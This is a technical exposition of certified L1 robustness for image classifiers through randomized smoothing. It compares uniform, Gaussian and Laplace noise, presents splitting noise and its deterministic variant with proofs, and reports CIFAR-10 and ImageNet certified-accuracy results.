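Lee and colleagues proved the second formula, and Levine and Feizi proved the more general Lipschitz statement. The first formula also works without a majority. For a class with 45% of the vote and nine rivals with about 6% each, it certifies a radius of 0.39λ, or 0.67σ. The Gaussian and Laplace formulas that use a separate p_B both give about 0.71σ for these shares.

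### Why the overlap bound is exact

With uniform noise, a bound based only on the overlap is tight, because every noisy image in the overlap has the same probability density before and after the shift.

Lee and colleagues show this by dividing the space into four regions: the part that only the cube around x covers, the overlap, the part that only the shifted cube covers, and everything outside both. The noise densities before and after the shift are constant within each region, so A's share depends only on how much of each region the base classifier assigns to A. The worst classifier returns A on as much as possible of the part that only the cube around x covers, and never in the part that only the shifted cube covers. A's share then falls by the fraction of the cube outside the overlap, or to zero if A had less than that.

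The single-pixel classifier that attains the Laplace bound also attains this one. It returns B when noise raises one colour value of the image more than t above its clean value. Uniform noise in one coordinate exceeds t with probability (λ − t)/(2λ). Setting this equal to 1 − p_A gives t = 2λ(p_A − 1/2), which is the certified radius, so raising the clean colour value by that amount produces a tie.

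Cohen and colleagues showed that the set of perturbations that Gaussian noise certifies is exactly an L2 ball, and they suspected that other noise would similarly suit other norms. With uniform noise, A keeps its majority whenever the overlap exceeds 3/2 − p_A. The region where this holds contains the L1 ball and touches its boundary only along the coordinate axes, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly over many values needs a larger L1 perturbation. With p_A = 0.99 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an even change must reach an L1 size of about 1.35λ before A can lose its majority, compared with 0.98λ for a change to one value.

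The difference matters for real images because no colour value can change by more than 1. At radius 4 and σ = 3.5 (λ = 6.06), the formula requires a vote share of 0.830, but the worst valid attack changes four values by 1 each, and a vote share of 0.791 is enough to withstand it. The published accuracies use the simple formula, so they slightly understate the accuracy certifiable with uniform noise at the larger radii.

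The proof also works if the half-width differs from pixel to pixel. With half-width λ_i in coordinate i, the overlap is at least 1 − Σ|δ_i|/(2λ_i), so the prediction is safe as long as

Σ |δ_i|/λ_i < 2p_A − 1.

*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) credits this kind of certificate to Eiras and colleagues and applies it to models that make many predictions from one input. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) derives it from a general rule for stretching any noise distribution. It also shows that shifting the noise by a constant, so that it is no longer centred on the image, leaves the guarantee unchanged and may raise the vote share. The guaranteed L1 radius is 2(p_A − 1/2) times the smallest λ_i, so, as with Laplace noise, it depends on the least noisy pixel.

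### The three formulas at the same noise level

Uniform noise has independent coordinates and a log-concave density, so the theorem of Yang and colleagues that gives the best possible L1 radii for Gaussian and Laplace noise applies to it as well, which allows a direct comparison. At noise level σ, the half-width is λ = 1.73σ and the Laplace scale is b = 0.71σ. For p_A = 0.8 the radii are

- uniform: 2 × 1.73σ × 0.3 = 1.04σ;
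- Gaussian: σΦ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.84σ;
- Laplace: 0.71σ × ln 2.5 = 0.65σ.

The table extends the calculation to other vote shares. The last row again uses the lower bound from 100,000 unanimous votes.

| p_A | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35σ | 0.25σ | 0.16σ |
| 0.8 | 1.04σ | 0.84σ | 0.65σ |
| 0.9 | 1.39σ | 1.28σ | 1.14σ |
| 0.95 | 1.56σ | 1.64σ | 1.63σ |
| 0.99 | 1.70σ | 2.33σ | 2.77σ |
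| 0.99993 | 1.73σ | 3.81σ | 6.28σ |

Uniform noise certifies a larger radius than Gaussian or Laplace noise at vote shares below about 0.933. Above that share, Gaussian noise certifies a larger radius than uniform noise, and above about 0.943, Laplace noise does too, which leaves uniform noise with the smallest radius of the three. For very narrow majorities, the uniform radius is 1.38 times the Gaussian one and 2.45 times the Laplace one.

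The shapes of the densities explain the order. Laplace noise has a sharp peak at zero, so a small shift of the input moves a large share of the probability across a decision boundary near the centre. The same shift moves less under uniform noise, which is spread evenly over its range. Laplace noise has the advantage when the boundary is far from the centre, because it has long tails. A rival class that holds only the outermost 1% of the noise is far away under Laplace noise, but just inside λ under uniform noise, which has no tails.

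The number of samples also matters less under uniform noise than under Gaussian or Laplace noise. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the certified radius is 99.986% of its maximum, λ, so more samples would barely increase it.

### Choosing the noise level freely

If σ is fixed, the table favours Laplace noise for large radii, since only near-unanimous votes reach 2σ or more. In practice, a designer who wants to certify a radius r can choose σ, and a wider uniform distribution can certify r with a fairly modest majority. The vote share it needs is 1/2 + r/(3.46σ), which is lower than the share Gaussian noise needs when r is below about 1.50σ, and lower than the share Laplace noise needs when r is below about 1.53σ.

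The noise levels that Levine and Feizi found best on CIFAR-10 fall in this range. When they repeated the uniform-noise experiments with ordinary noisy training, the best σ for each of the eight radii from 0.5 to 4 put r between 0.86σ and 1.25σ. At radius 4 the best σ was 3.5, where certification requires a vote share of 0.83 with uniform noise, 0.87 with Gaussian noise and 0.90 with Laplace noise. Radius 4 is an exception with stability training, because the best σ was 2.5, where certification requires a share of 0.96 with uniform noise and 0.95 with Gaussian noise.

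These figures suggest why uniform noise can do better overall, but they do not prove it. They are based on the assumption that a network would get the same vote shares under each kind of noise, and on noise levels chosen to suit uniform noise. Laplace noise might do better at a smaller σ, where the network makes fewer errors and more of its votes are nearly unanimous. The only way to find out which noise is better is to train and certify networks over a range of noise levels.

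### Why a cube suits the L1 norm

Yang and colleagues also give a geometric reason to expect cube-shaped noise to do well. Suppose the noise is uniform over a body of volume 1. When the input moves slightly, the body shifts to cover some new space, and the worst base classifier assigns all of that space to the rival class. The volume of the new space is the distance moved times the area of the shadow that the body casts in that direction. An L1 attacker gains most by moving along a single coordinate axis, so the best body is the one whose largest shadow along any axis is as small as possible, which is the cube. For L2 attacks, the best body is the ball. The general solution is called a Wulff crystal, after the physicist who proposed in 1901 that crystals take such shapes to minimize their surface energy.

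In thousands of dimensions, a ball's shadow is about 1.65 times as large as that of a cube of equal volume. The shadow of the diamond-shaped L1 ball, which has the same shape as Laplace noise's surfaces of equal density, is about 2.72 times as large. Yang and colleagues extend the result from uniform noise to other symmetric densities. Among those whose level sets (the regions where the density exceeds a given value) have the same volumes, a vote share of one half changes most slowly under an L1 shift when the level sets are cubes.

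Yang and colleagues state that this theorem applies only to vote shares close to one half, meaning images that a smoothed classifier barely gets right. It also fixes the volumes of the level sets, whereas the experiments fix the variance. A ball or diamond has a smaller variance than a cube of the same volume, so at equal σ the ball's disadvantage shrinks from a factor of 1.65 to 1.38, and the diamond's from 2.72 to 2.45. The three radius formulas differ by the same factors of 1.38 and 2.45 for narrow majorities.

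A simpler argument for uniform noise applies when the noise has independent, log-concave coordinates and fixed variance. Near a vote share of one half, the certified radius is inversely proportional to the peak density. The uniform distribution has the lowest peak density of any distribution with a given variance, so it gives the largest radius there. Neither argument can be used to predict how well a network can recognize images under the noise.

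### Measured against Laplace noise

Yang and colleagues trained the same networks in the same way for each kind of noise: a Wide ResNet for 120 passes through CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for 30 passes through ImageNet. They added noise from the distribution under test to the training images, certified with 100,000 samples per image, and reported the best noise level for each radius. The certified accuracies in percent were:

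| Dataset and noise | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 2.5 | r = 3 | r = 3.5 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 24 | 16 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 51 | 43 | 33 | 27 | 22 | 18 |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 31 | 26 | 22 | 19 | 17 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 46 | 42 | 37 | 33 | 28 | 25 |

Uniform noise does better at every radius, by 9 to 27 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7 to 16 points on ImageNet. The gaps are too large for sampling error to explain, except perhaps at the smallest radius on ImageNet. Gaussian noise also did clearly worse than uniform noise on both datasets, although Yang and colleagues show its L1 results only as curves. When Levine and Feizi repeated the uniform-noise experiments on CIFAR-10, all their figures were within 1.5 points of the originals.

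The comparison is not fully even at large radii, because Yang and colleagues tested every distribution at seven noise levels from 0.15 to 1.5 but tested only cube-shaped noise at eight further levels, up to 3.5. To certify radius 4, Laplace noise needs a vote share of 0.989 at σ = 1.5 but would need only 0.90 at σ = 3.5. Laplace noise may therefore do better than 3% with more noise. It is unknown how much the wider range contributed to the gap.

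This problem does not affect the two smallest radii. In the repeat by Levine and Feizi, the best uniform models at radii 0.5 and 1 had noise levels of 0.5 and 1.0, within the range common to all distributions. The 20-point lead at radius 1 on CIFAR-10 is therefore stronger evidence for uniform noise than the sixfold ratio at radius 4.

### Stability training and extra data

Yang and colleagues then retrained their uniform-noise models with stability training, giving its penalty six times the weight of the ordinary classification error on the clean image. For CIFAR-10 they also tried two sources of extra data. One variant started from a network trained on a version of ImageNet with small images. The other added 500,000 unlabelled pictures from the web, to which a network trained on CIFAR-10 had assigned classes. The certified accuracies in percent were:

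| Dataset and training, uniform noise | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 2.5 | r = 3 | r = 3.5 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, stability | 60 | 55 | 51 | 48 | 45 | 43 | 41 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, stability | 70 | 60 | 53 | 47 | 43 | 39 | 35 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, stability and unlabelled pictures | 74 | 63 | 54 | 48 | 43 | 38 | 34 | 31 |
| CIFAR-10, stability and pre-training | 74 | 62 | 55 | 48 | 43 | 40 | 37 | 33 |

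On CIFAR-10, stability training adds at most 4 points up to radius 2 and 10 to 13 points at larger radii. On ImageNet, it adds 5 or 6 points at the smaller radii and 14 at radius 4. Extra data helps mainly at the ends of the range, adding 4 points at radius 0.5 and up to 5 at radius 4.

Stability training raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. At σ = 2.5 on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi measured a clean accuracy of 62.5% with ordinary noisy training and 57.5% with stability training. At radius 3, certified accuracy was 26.0% with ordinary training and 38.6% with stability training. Certifying radius 3 at this noise level requires a vote share of 0.85, so the stability-trained model classifies fewer images correctly but reaches that share on many more of them. It was also the best stability-trained model at all four radii from 2.5 to 4, whereas ordinary training needed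 three different noise levels to get its best results at those radii. The choice of σ therefore matters less with stability training.

Only the rows with ordinary noisy training fairly show how much better uniform noise is than Laplace noise, because Yang and colleagues retrained only their best models with stability training. A more one-sided vote should help Laplace noise too, and near-unanimous votes increase the certified radius more under its formula than under the uniform one.

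### Other noise with cubical level sets

The shape argument applies to any noise with cubic level sets, not just uniform noise. Yang and colleagues also tested exponential and power-law noise whose density depends only on the largest absolute value among the coordinates. With each family's parameters chosen by search, these distributions matched the accuracy of uniform noise on CIFAR-10 but did not exceed it. Noise with other level sets, including an exponential family based on the L1 norm and a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, did worse.

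The tie is expected from the formulas. For exponential noise with density proportional to e^(−‖z‖∞/s), where ‖z‖∞ is the largest absolute value and s is a scale, the certified L1 radius is 2ds(p_A − 1/2). In high dimensions, ‖z‖∞ is almost always close to ds, so nearly all noisy copies lie near the surface of one cube, as they also do with uniform noise. For 3,072 values and equal σ, the two radius formulas differ by only 0.05%. Exponential noise has tails, and its radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1, but that growth starts only above a vote share of about 0.9998 and adds almost nothing at any share that 100,000 samples can establish.

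Yang and colleagues also examined noise with extra probability near the clean image, which Zhang and colleagues had proposed as a remedy for the thin shell. They found no evidence that the extra probability helps, and at equal σ it only reduced the certified radii.

### How much comes from better training

The larger radii for contested votes explain only part of the improvement. Yang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with two older network types. In a fully connected network, which ignores pixel positions, clean accuracy at a given σ was identical for uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. Uniform noise still certified more images, but by a smaller margin. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, clean accuracy was much higher under uniform noise, and in the Wide ResNet the difference was larger still. They conclude that the gain comes much more from how well a network learns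 under uniform noise than from the certificate.

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in two further experiments, each using a fixed rotation in the 3,072-dimensional space of images. Uniform noise kept some of its accuracy advantage when they rotated only the images, but lost it when they rotated only the noise. The certificates no longer apply after rotation, so these tests compare clean accuracy only. Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage to an interaction between the noise, the convolutional layers and the structure of images. Rotating the noise probably removed the advantage because a general rotation turns each noise value into a weighted sum of thousands of independent values. By the central limit theorem, such sums are close to Gaussian whatever the original noise was, so the network receives almost the same noise in every case.

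The dependence on shape is a problem for the method of Lin and colleagues, which estimates vote shares by running the network once instead of on many noisy copies of the image. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the clean image and uses only the noise's mean and covariance to compute how the noise spreads through it. Uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise with the same σ therefore give the same estimated vote shares for the same network, although Yang and colleagues found that real networks respond to them differently.

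The linear approximation also assumes small noise, but at σ = 1 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of about 55, as large as that of an all-white image. The method's confidence bound covers the random draws from the approximate distribution but not the error of the approximation. Without a bound on that error, a radius computed from such an estimate is unproven, even if the uniform-noise formula is correct.

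## Splitting noise in place of added noise

The proof for uniform noise requires independent noise in every colour value. Thousands of independent random numbers have too many combinations to go through, so the vote share has to be estimated by sampling. The splitting noise of Levine and Feizi gives the same Lipschitz constant, 1/(2λ), without requiring independence. It cuts the range from 0 to 1 at random points and shows the base classifier only which piece each colour value lies in, with nothing added to the image. At high noise levels, networks also learn better from images in this form.

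### One random cut per colour value

For λ of at least 1/2, the method draws a cut s_i uniformly from [0, 2λ] for each colour value x_i. The noisy value x̃_i is the midpoint of the piece of [0, 1] that contains x_i:

- s_i/2, if the cut lies below 1 and x_i is at or below the cut;
- (s_i + 1)/2, if x_i is above the cut;
- 1/2, if the cut lies above 1 and leaves the range whole.

With λ = 1, a clean value of 0.3 has these possible outcomes:

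| Position of the cut | Probability | Example of a cut | Piece containing 0.3 | Noisy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Between 0.3 and 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Above 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

A noisy value of 0.25 means that the cut was at 0.5 and the clean value was at most 0.5, while a noisy value of 0.6 means that the cut was at 0.2 and the clean value was above 0.2. Each noisy value therefore gives the result of one comparison between the clean value and a random cut, except that a noisy value of exactly 1/2 gives no information. Neighbouring pixels often have similar clean values but different cuts, so a network can still estimate the brightness of a region by combining many comparisons.

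Levine and Feizi label their noise levels by σ = λ/√3 to match the experiments with uniform noise. For splitting noise, σ is only a label, because the noisy values always stay between 0 and 1 and so cannot have a standard deviation as large as 3.5.

### Several cuts at low noise levels

If λ is below 1/2, a single cut would sometimes leave a piece wider than 2λ. The method therefore cuts the range at s_i, s_i + 2λ, s_i + 4λ and so on, up to 1. With k = ⌈(x_i − s_i)/(2λ)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number, the piece that contains x_i runs from

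max(s_i + 2λ(k − 1), 0) to min(s_i + 2λk, 1),

and x̃_i is again its midpoint.

If λ = 0.2 and the first cut is at 0.1, the others are at 0.5 and 0.9, so a clean value of 0.6 becomes 0.7 and a clean value of 0.3 stays at 0.3. The rule also covers λ ≥ 1/2, because every cut after s_i then lies at or above 1 and has no effect. λ = 1/2 corresponds to σ = 0.29, so of the 15 noise levels that Levine and Feizi tested, only the two lowest, 0.15 and 0.25, use more than one cut.

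### The proof

Let an attacker change the image x to x′ = x + δ, and apply the same cuts to both images.

1. If no cut falls between x_i and x′_i, both lie in the same piece and have the same noisy value.
2. The cuts are 2λ apart and their starting point is uniformly random. A cut therefore falls between x_i and x′_i with probability |δ_i|/(2λ), or with certainty if the change is 2λ or more.
3. The probability that at least one colour value gets a different noisy value is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). This is the union bound.
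4. If all noisy values agree, the base classifier receives the same image and gives the same answer. Every vote share therefore changes by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

Vote shares are thus 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz in L1, and the certified radius is

R = λ(p_A − p_B),

the same formula that the overlap of two cubes gives for uniform noise. The argument also works if the base classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class instead of a single vote.

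The proof does not require the cuts to be independent, because the union bound holds for any events. Each cut only has to be uniform on [0, 2λ] on its own. Suppose λ = 1 and two colour values change by 0.3 and 0.1, so that a cut separates them from their clean values with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05. If the cuts are independent, at least one noisy value differs with probability 0.1925. If both colour values share the same cut, the probability is 0.2 when the two changes cover separate parts of the range and 0.15 when the smaller change lies inside the larger. No arrangement gives more than 0.2, the value in the bound. A single random number can therefore set all the cuts, which allows an exact count of the votes for image files.

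*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) also makes the distance between cuts random, in order to certify other measures of change. With a fixed distance of 2λ, the probability of separating two values rises linearly with their difference until it reaches 1. Mixing different distances makes this probability a concave function g of the difference. Changing each colour value i by δ_i then changes the vote shares by at most the sum of g(|δ_i|).

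For example, let the distance be 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise the square of a uniform random number between 0 and 1. A cut then separates two values that differ by z with probability √z, so the certificate covers the sum of the square roots of the changes. In this version, the base classifier must take both ends of each piece as input, because the midpoint no longer determines them. Random distances cannot certify L2 changes this way, because g would have to be z², which is not concave.

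### Why added noise needs independence

Levine and Feizi use a two-pixel example to show that uniform added noise loses its guarantee if its components are dependent. Each pixel has one value, λ is 1/2, and both pixels receive the same random number ε, drawn uniformly from [−0.5, 0.5]. The base classifier returns A if the first noisy value exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and B otherwise.

The clean points are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), and the L1 distance between them is

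|0.8 − 0.6| + |0.2 − 0.4| = 0.4.

Because the noise is equal in both pixels, it cancels in the comparison. Whatever ε is, the first value exceeds the second by 0.6 at (0.8, 0.2) and by 0.2 at (0.6, 0.4), so A gets the whole vote at the first point and none of it at the second. If vote shares were 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz, this move, which covers a distance of 0.4, could change them by at most 0.4. The radius formula would also give a radius of 0.5 at the first point, but the prediction already changes at (0.7, 0.3), a distance of 0.2 away, where the difference is exactly 0.4 and the classifier returns B.

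The same classifier respects the bound under independent added noise and under splitting noise with one cut for both pixels:

| Noise with λ = 1/2 | Share of A at (0.8, 0.2) | Share of A at (0.6, 0.4) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added, independent | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Added, equal in both pixels | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Splitting, same cut for both pixels | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The last row follows from the definition. With a common cut s, the first noisy value exceeds the second by 0.5 if s falls between the two clean values and equals it otherwise. The cut falls between 0.2 and 0.8 with probability 0.6, and between 0.4 and 0.6 with probability 0.2. The difference of 0.4 between these probabilities is the largest that the Lipschitz bound allows.

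When the same noise value is added to both pixels of a two-pixel image, the noisy copies of the two clean points form two parallel line segments. The segments never meet, although the ranges of noisy values for each pixel overlap widely. With independent noise, the noisy copies fill two squares that share 64% of their area. The certificate requires the noisy copies of the two points to overlap, which the distribution of the noise in each pixel alone does not guarantee.

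With splitting noise, any two clean images that can produce the same noisy image do so through the same cuts, and so with the same probability, however the cuts are linked. With added noise, two clean images need different noise vectors to reach the same noisy image, and these may have very different probabilities if their components are linked. Levine and Feizi prove that for λ = 1/2 the two methods give equivalent noisy images, up to a fixed rescaling, only if all components are independent. The two-pixel example shows that added noise cannot be used with arbitrary links, but it does not show that every departure from independence breaks the certificate.

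### Noisy values that say nothing about the image

Splitting noise has a second advantage only when λ exceeds 1/2. Under uniform added noise, a noisy value z can come from any clean value within λ of it. If z lies between 1 − λ and λ, it is within λ of both 0 and 1, so every possible clean value produces it with the same probability density, and z gives no information about the pixel's clean value.

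With λ = 1.5, this band runs from −0.5 to 1.5 and contains two thirds of all noisy values. At σ = 3.5 (λ = 6.06), noisy values range from about −6 to 7, and the band covers everything except a strip of width 1 at each end. About 92% of the values fall inside it, so only about 250 of the 3,072 colour values in a noisy CIFAR-10 image carry any information, and a network has to learn to ignore the rest.

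Splitting noise hides the same proportion of values, (2λ − 1)/(2λ), because that is the probability of a cut above 1. But it replaces all of them with 1/2. The network has to ignore one constant instead of a wide range of random numbers. Levine and Feizi show the connection with a formula that turns uniform added noise into splitting noise, one colour value at a time:

| Noisy value z under added noise | Converted value |
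|---|---|
| Below 1 − λ | (z + λ)/2 |
| From 1 − λ to λ | 1/2 |
| Above λ | (z − λ + 1)/2 |

If the added noise is independent, the converted images have the same distribution as images with splitting noise and independent cuts. The conversion loses no information about the clean image, since replacing each 1/2 with a random draw from the band would undo it in distribution. An ideal base classifier would therefore do equally well with either kind of noise. The certificates are also the same, so any difference in results must come from how well real networks learn with each kind.

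On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi compared uniform added noise with independent splitting noise, estimating the votes by sampling for both. The two performed very similarly at intermediate noise levels, but splitting noise was clearly better at high ones. This fits the explanation, although the uninformative band appears as soon as σ exceeds 0.29. The band seems to do little harm when it is moderate and serious harm only when it contains most of the image. They also found ImageNet pictures at σ = 3.5 somewhat easier to recognize under splitting noise.

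### Whether a denoiser closes the gap

Since a simple formula separates the two kinds of noise, a network might be able to learn the necessary correction. Levine and Feizi tested this on CIFAR-10 by placing a denoiser, a network that tries to recover the clean image, in front of the classifier. They used published code with its default settings at three noise levels, without stability training, and tried three designs:

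- One denoiser learned to make a fixed classifier give the same outputs on the denoised copy as on the clean image. It never compared pixel values directly.
- Another learned to reproduce the clean pixel values, with the mean squared error as its measure. Its output went to a classifier trained only on clean images.
- The last design started from a denoiser trained on pixel values, then trained it further together with a new classifier on noisy images.

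At σ of 2.0 and above, independent splitting noise remained ahead of added noise with all of these designs. The one apparent exception is at σ = 3.5 with the pixel-value denoiser and no retraining, where added noise seems to certify more images at large radii. But that classifier has a clean accuracy of about 10%, no better than giving every image the same label.

Levine and Feizi suggest that the wide band of random values may be hard for the denoiser itself to learn. The experiment supports this only partly, because the denoisers were trained to restore clean images or classifier outputs, never to convert added noise to splitting noise. Anyone who wants to keep sampling added noise can make this conversion without training a denoiser. Applying the formula before the base classifier gives independent splitting noise exactly, and the certificate for uniform noise still holds because the conversion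 counts as part of the base classifier.

### In what sense the bound is tight

The Lipschitz constant cannot be lowered for any λ or any way of linking the cuts. Levine and Feizi prove this with a base classifier that depends on only one noisy value. For λ of at least 1/2, the classifier returns A if that value exceeds 1/2 and B otherwise. If the clean value is 0, the noisy value never exceeds 1/2. If the clean value is 1, the noisy value exceeds 1/2 whenever the cut lies below 1, which happens with probability 1/(2λ). The vote share of A therefore rises by exactly 1/(2λ) over an L1 distance of 1.

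For smaller λ, the classifier tests whether the noisy value exceeds λ. The noisy value never exceeds λ when the clean value is 0 and always does when the clean value is 2λ, so the vote share rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 2λ.

The certified radius is not necessarily the largest possible. It is tight if, for every vote share above one half, some base classifier with that share at x produces a tie exactly at the certified distance. Cohen and colleagues proved tightness for Gaussian noise in L2, but for splitting noise it depends on how the cuts are linked.

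Suppose every colour value has the same cut and λ = 2. The cut lies above 1 with probability 3/4, and the image then becomes uniform grey. If class A has 0.9 of the vote, the grey image must be classified as A, since all other noisy images together have only 1/4 of the vote. A therefore keeps at least 3/4 of the vote at every possible input, so no change to the image can alter the prediction. The formula nevertheless certifies a radius of only 2 × 2 × 0.4 = 1.6.

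A classifier like this is useless because it returns the class of the grey image for every input. The same happens for any λ above 1 if all cuts are equal and the base classifier returns one class per noisy image. Levine and Feizi avoid the problem by giving the cuts fixed offsets from one another, so that they do not all lie above 1 at once.

A more practical way to tighten the certificate is to use the fact that no colour value can change by more than 1. With independent cuts, this lowers the vote share needed for radius 4 at σ = 3.5 from 0.830 to 0.791, the same reduction as with uniform added noise. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) derives certificates that use the limited range of image values, and reports significantly better certified L1 robustness without changing the classifier or the noise.

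Linked cuts can remove this slack. Suppose the attacker changes four values from 0 to 1, and the offsets ensure that no two of their cuts lie below 1 together. The attack then changes at most one of the four noisy values at a time, so the probability that any of them changes equals the union bound of 0.33. If the base classifier returns B whenever one of these values exceeds 1/2, A loses the full 0.33 of the vote. With such offsets, the limited range of the colour values does not lower the vote share needed for radius 4.

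## Deterministic certificates without sampling

The proof for splitting noise allows the cuts in different colour values to depend on one another, so a single number can set them all. For an image file, that number needs only a few thousand possible values, so a computer can try every one. Levine and Feizi's deterministic splitting noise (DSSN) uses this idea to count the votes exactly instead of estimating them from samples. Its certificates have no probability of error, and on CIFAR-10 they cover more images than uniform-noise certificates at every radius from 0.5 to 4.

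### From random cuts to a finite list

The construction has five steps:

1. The input is quantized, so every colour value is a multiple of 1/q, with q = 255 for ordinary image files.
2. The cuts lie only on half-steps, midway between neighbouring grid values: 1/(2q), 3/(2q) and so on up to 2λ − 1/(2q). The designer rounds 2λ down to a multiple of 1/q, which leaves exactly 2λq positions.
3. Before training, the designer draws a fixed offset v_i for each colour value i. Each offset is a multiple of 1/q below 2λ.
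4. A single number, s_base, takes each of the 2λq half-steps in turn. The cut for colour value i is s_i = (s_base + v_i) mod 2λ, which means that a cut pushed past 2λ re-enters from 0.
5. The base classifier labels the noisy image for every value of s_base, and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the most votes.

As s_base runs through its values, each cut takes each half-step value exactly once. Each cut is therefore uniform on its own, which is all that the proof for splitting noise requires. Independent cuts would have (2λq)^d combinations, or 3,091^3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 3.5. Linking the cuts reduces the number of noisy images to 3,091.

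Levine and Feizi generate the offsets with a pseudorandom number generator and store only its seed. Their published code takes the seed as an input for both training and certification. The offsets must be the same for every image, because otherwise a clean image and its altered copy could receive different cuts, and the comparison between them would fail. The proof holds for any fixed offsets, even if the attacker knows them.

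Training uses each image once per pass through the data, with one randomly chosen s_base, so the 120 passes used for CIFAR-10 cover at most 120 of the 3,091 possible patterns for each image.

### Why the cuts need different offsets

Equal cuts would waste most votes when λ is large, because all the cuts would lie above 1 at once and turn the whole image grey. At σ = 3.5, this would happen for 2,836 of the 3,091 half-steps.

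Random offsets spread the same information over the whole list, so each noisy image shows comparison results for roughly 253 of the 3,072 colour values.

The offsets only shift the order in which each cut visits the half-steps. The proof would also hold for any other order, but storing a separate random order for each colour value would take a lot of memory. In their later work on fractional distances, Levine and Feizi tried such orders on CIFAR-10 and found no practical benefit.

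### A toy case with five votes

This example uses an image with two colour values, x = (1/4, 3/4), on a grid with q = 4 steps, with 2λ = 5/4 and v = (0, 1/2). So s_base has 2λq = 5 possible values. The table lists the resulting cuts and noisy inputs, first for x and then with the first colour value raised by one level, from 1/4 to 1/2.

| s_base | Cuts | Noisy input for (1/4, 3/4) | Noisy input for (1/2, 3/4) |
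|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1/8, 5/8 | 9/16, 13/16 | 9/16, 13/16 |
| 3/8 | 3/8, 7/8 | 3/16, 7/16 | 11/16, 7/16 |
| 5/8 | 5/8, 9/8 | 5/16, 1/2 | 5/16, 1/2 |
| 7/8 | 7/8, 1/8 | 7/16, 9/16 | 7/16, 9/16 |
| 9/8 | 9/8, 3/8 | 1/2, 11/16 | 1/2, 11/16 |

Only the second row changes, because 3/8 is the only half-step between 1/4 and 1/2. The other four noisy inputs are the same for both images, so the base classifier gives them the same labels. The move therefore changes at most one of the five votes, and only if the base classifier labels the two noisy inputs in the second row differently.

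The offset v = (0, 1/2) also ensures that the noisy input in every row depends on at least one of the two colour values. With v = (0, 0), both cuts would equal 9/8 in the last row, so the noisy input would be (1/2, 1/2) for every image and that row's vote would be the same for all of them.

A larger change can put fewer votes at risk than the number of levels it spans. Suppose the first colour value rises to 1/2 and the second to 1, a change of two levels in total. They cross the cuts at 3/8 and 7/8, which are in the same row, so again only one vote is at risk. If the second value falls to 1/2 instead, it crosses the cut at 5/8 in the first row, and the attacker can change two votes.

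### The radius in votes

The same counting works for any image and any λ:

1. Exactly one half-step lies between two neighbouring grid values. Moving one colour value by one level therefore crosses a cut for exactly one value of s_base.
2. A perturbation that moves the colour values by m levels in total can change at most m votes.
3. Each changed vote reduces A's lead over B by at most 2, which happens when a vote moves from A to B.
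4. A still leads as long as 2m is less than n_A − n_B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of votes.
5. Moving m levels is an L1 change of m/q, which gives the radius

R = (n_A − n_B)/(2q).

Dividing the votes by their total, 2λq, turns this into λ(p_A − p_B), the general formula for splitting noise. In the toy case, a vote of four to one gives R = 3/8. A move of one level, or 1/4, is safe, but a move of two levels could reverse the result.

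Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of the class that comes first in a fixed order, which lets them certify changes up to and including the stated radius. A then withstands a change of m levels if it leads B by at least 2m votes and comes before B in the order. If B comes first, A must lead by at least 2m + 1 votes.

### What exact counting gains

DSSN counts every vote, so p_B, the runner-up's share, is known exactly. Suppose class A has 0.45 of the vote, runner-up B has 0.20, and the remaining classes share 0.35. DSSN certifies a radius of 0.25λ, or 1.5 at σ = 3.5. The usual sampling procedure certifies nothing, because A has no majority.

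Knowing p_B also increases the certified radius for images with a clear majority. With p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, DSSN certifies a radius of 0.7λ, while the formula that uses only p_A gives 0.6λ. The statistical margin from 100,000 samples reduces the radius by much less, about 0.01λ at the same p_A.

Sampled methods could also estimate p_B. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) examines this option. Any class could be the strongest rival, so each needs its own confidence bound. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted failure probability by the number of classes, which widens each interval. The paper also gives a counterexample to dividing the failure probability between only the top two classes.

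Their own method uses a first batch of samples to put the less frequent classes into one group. If that group has more votes than the runner-up, the method takes classes out of it and treats them separately. This usually leaves three to five groups, so on ImageNet it divides the failure probability by at most five instead of 1,000. The experiments used Gaussian noise and the L2 norm, but the intervals apply to vote shares under any noise.

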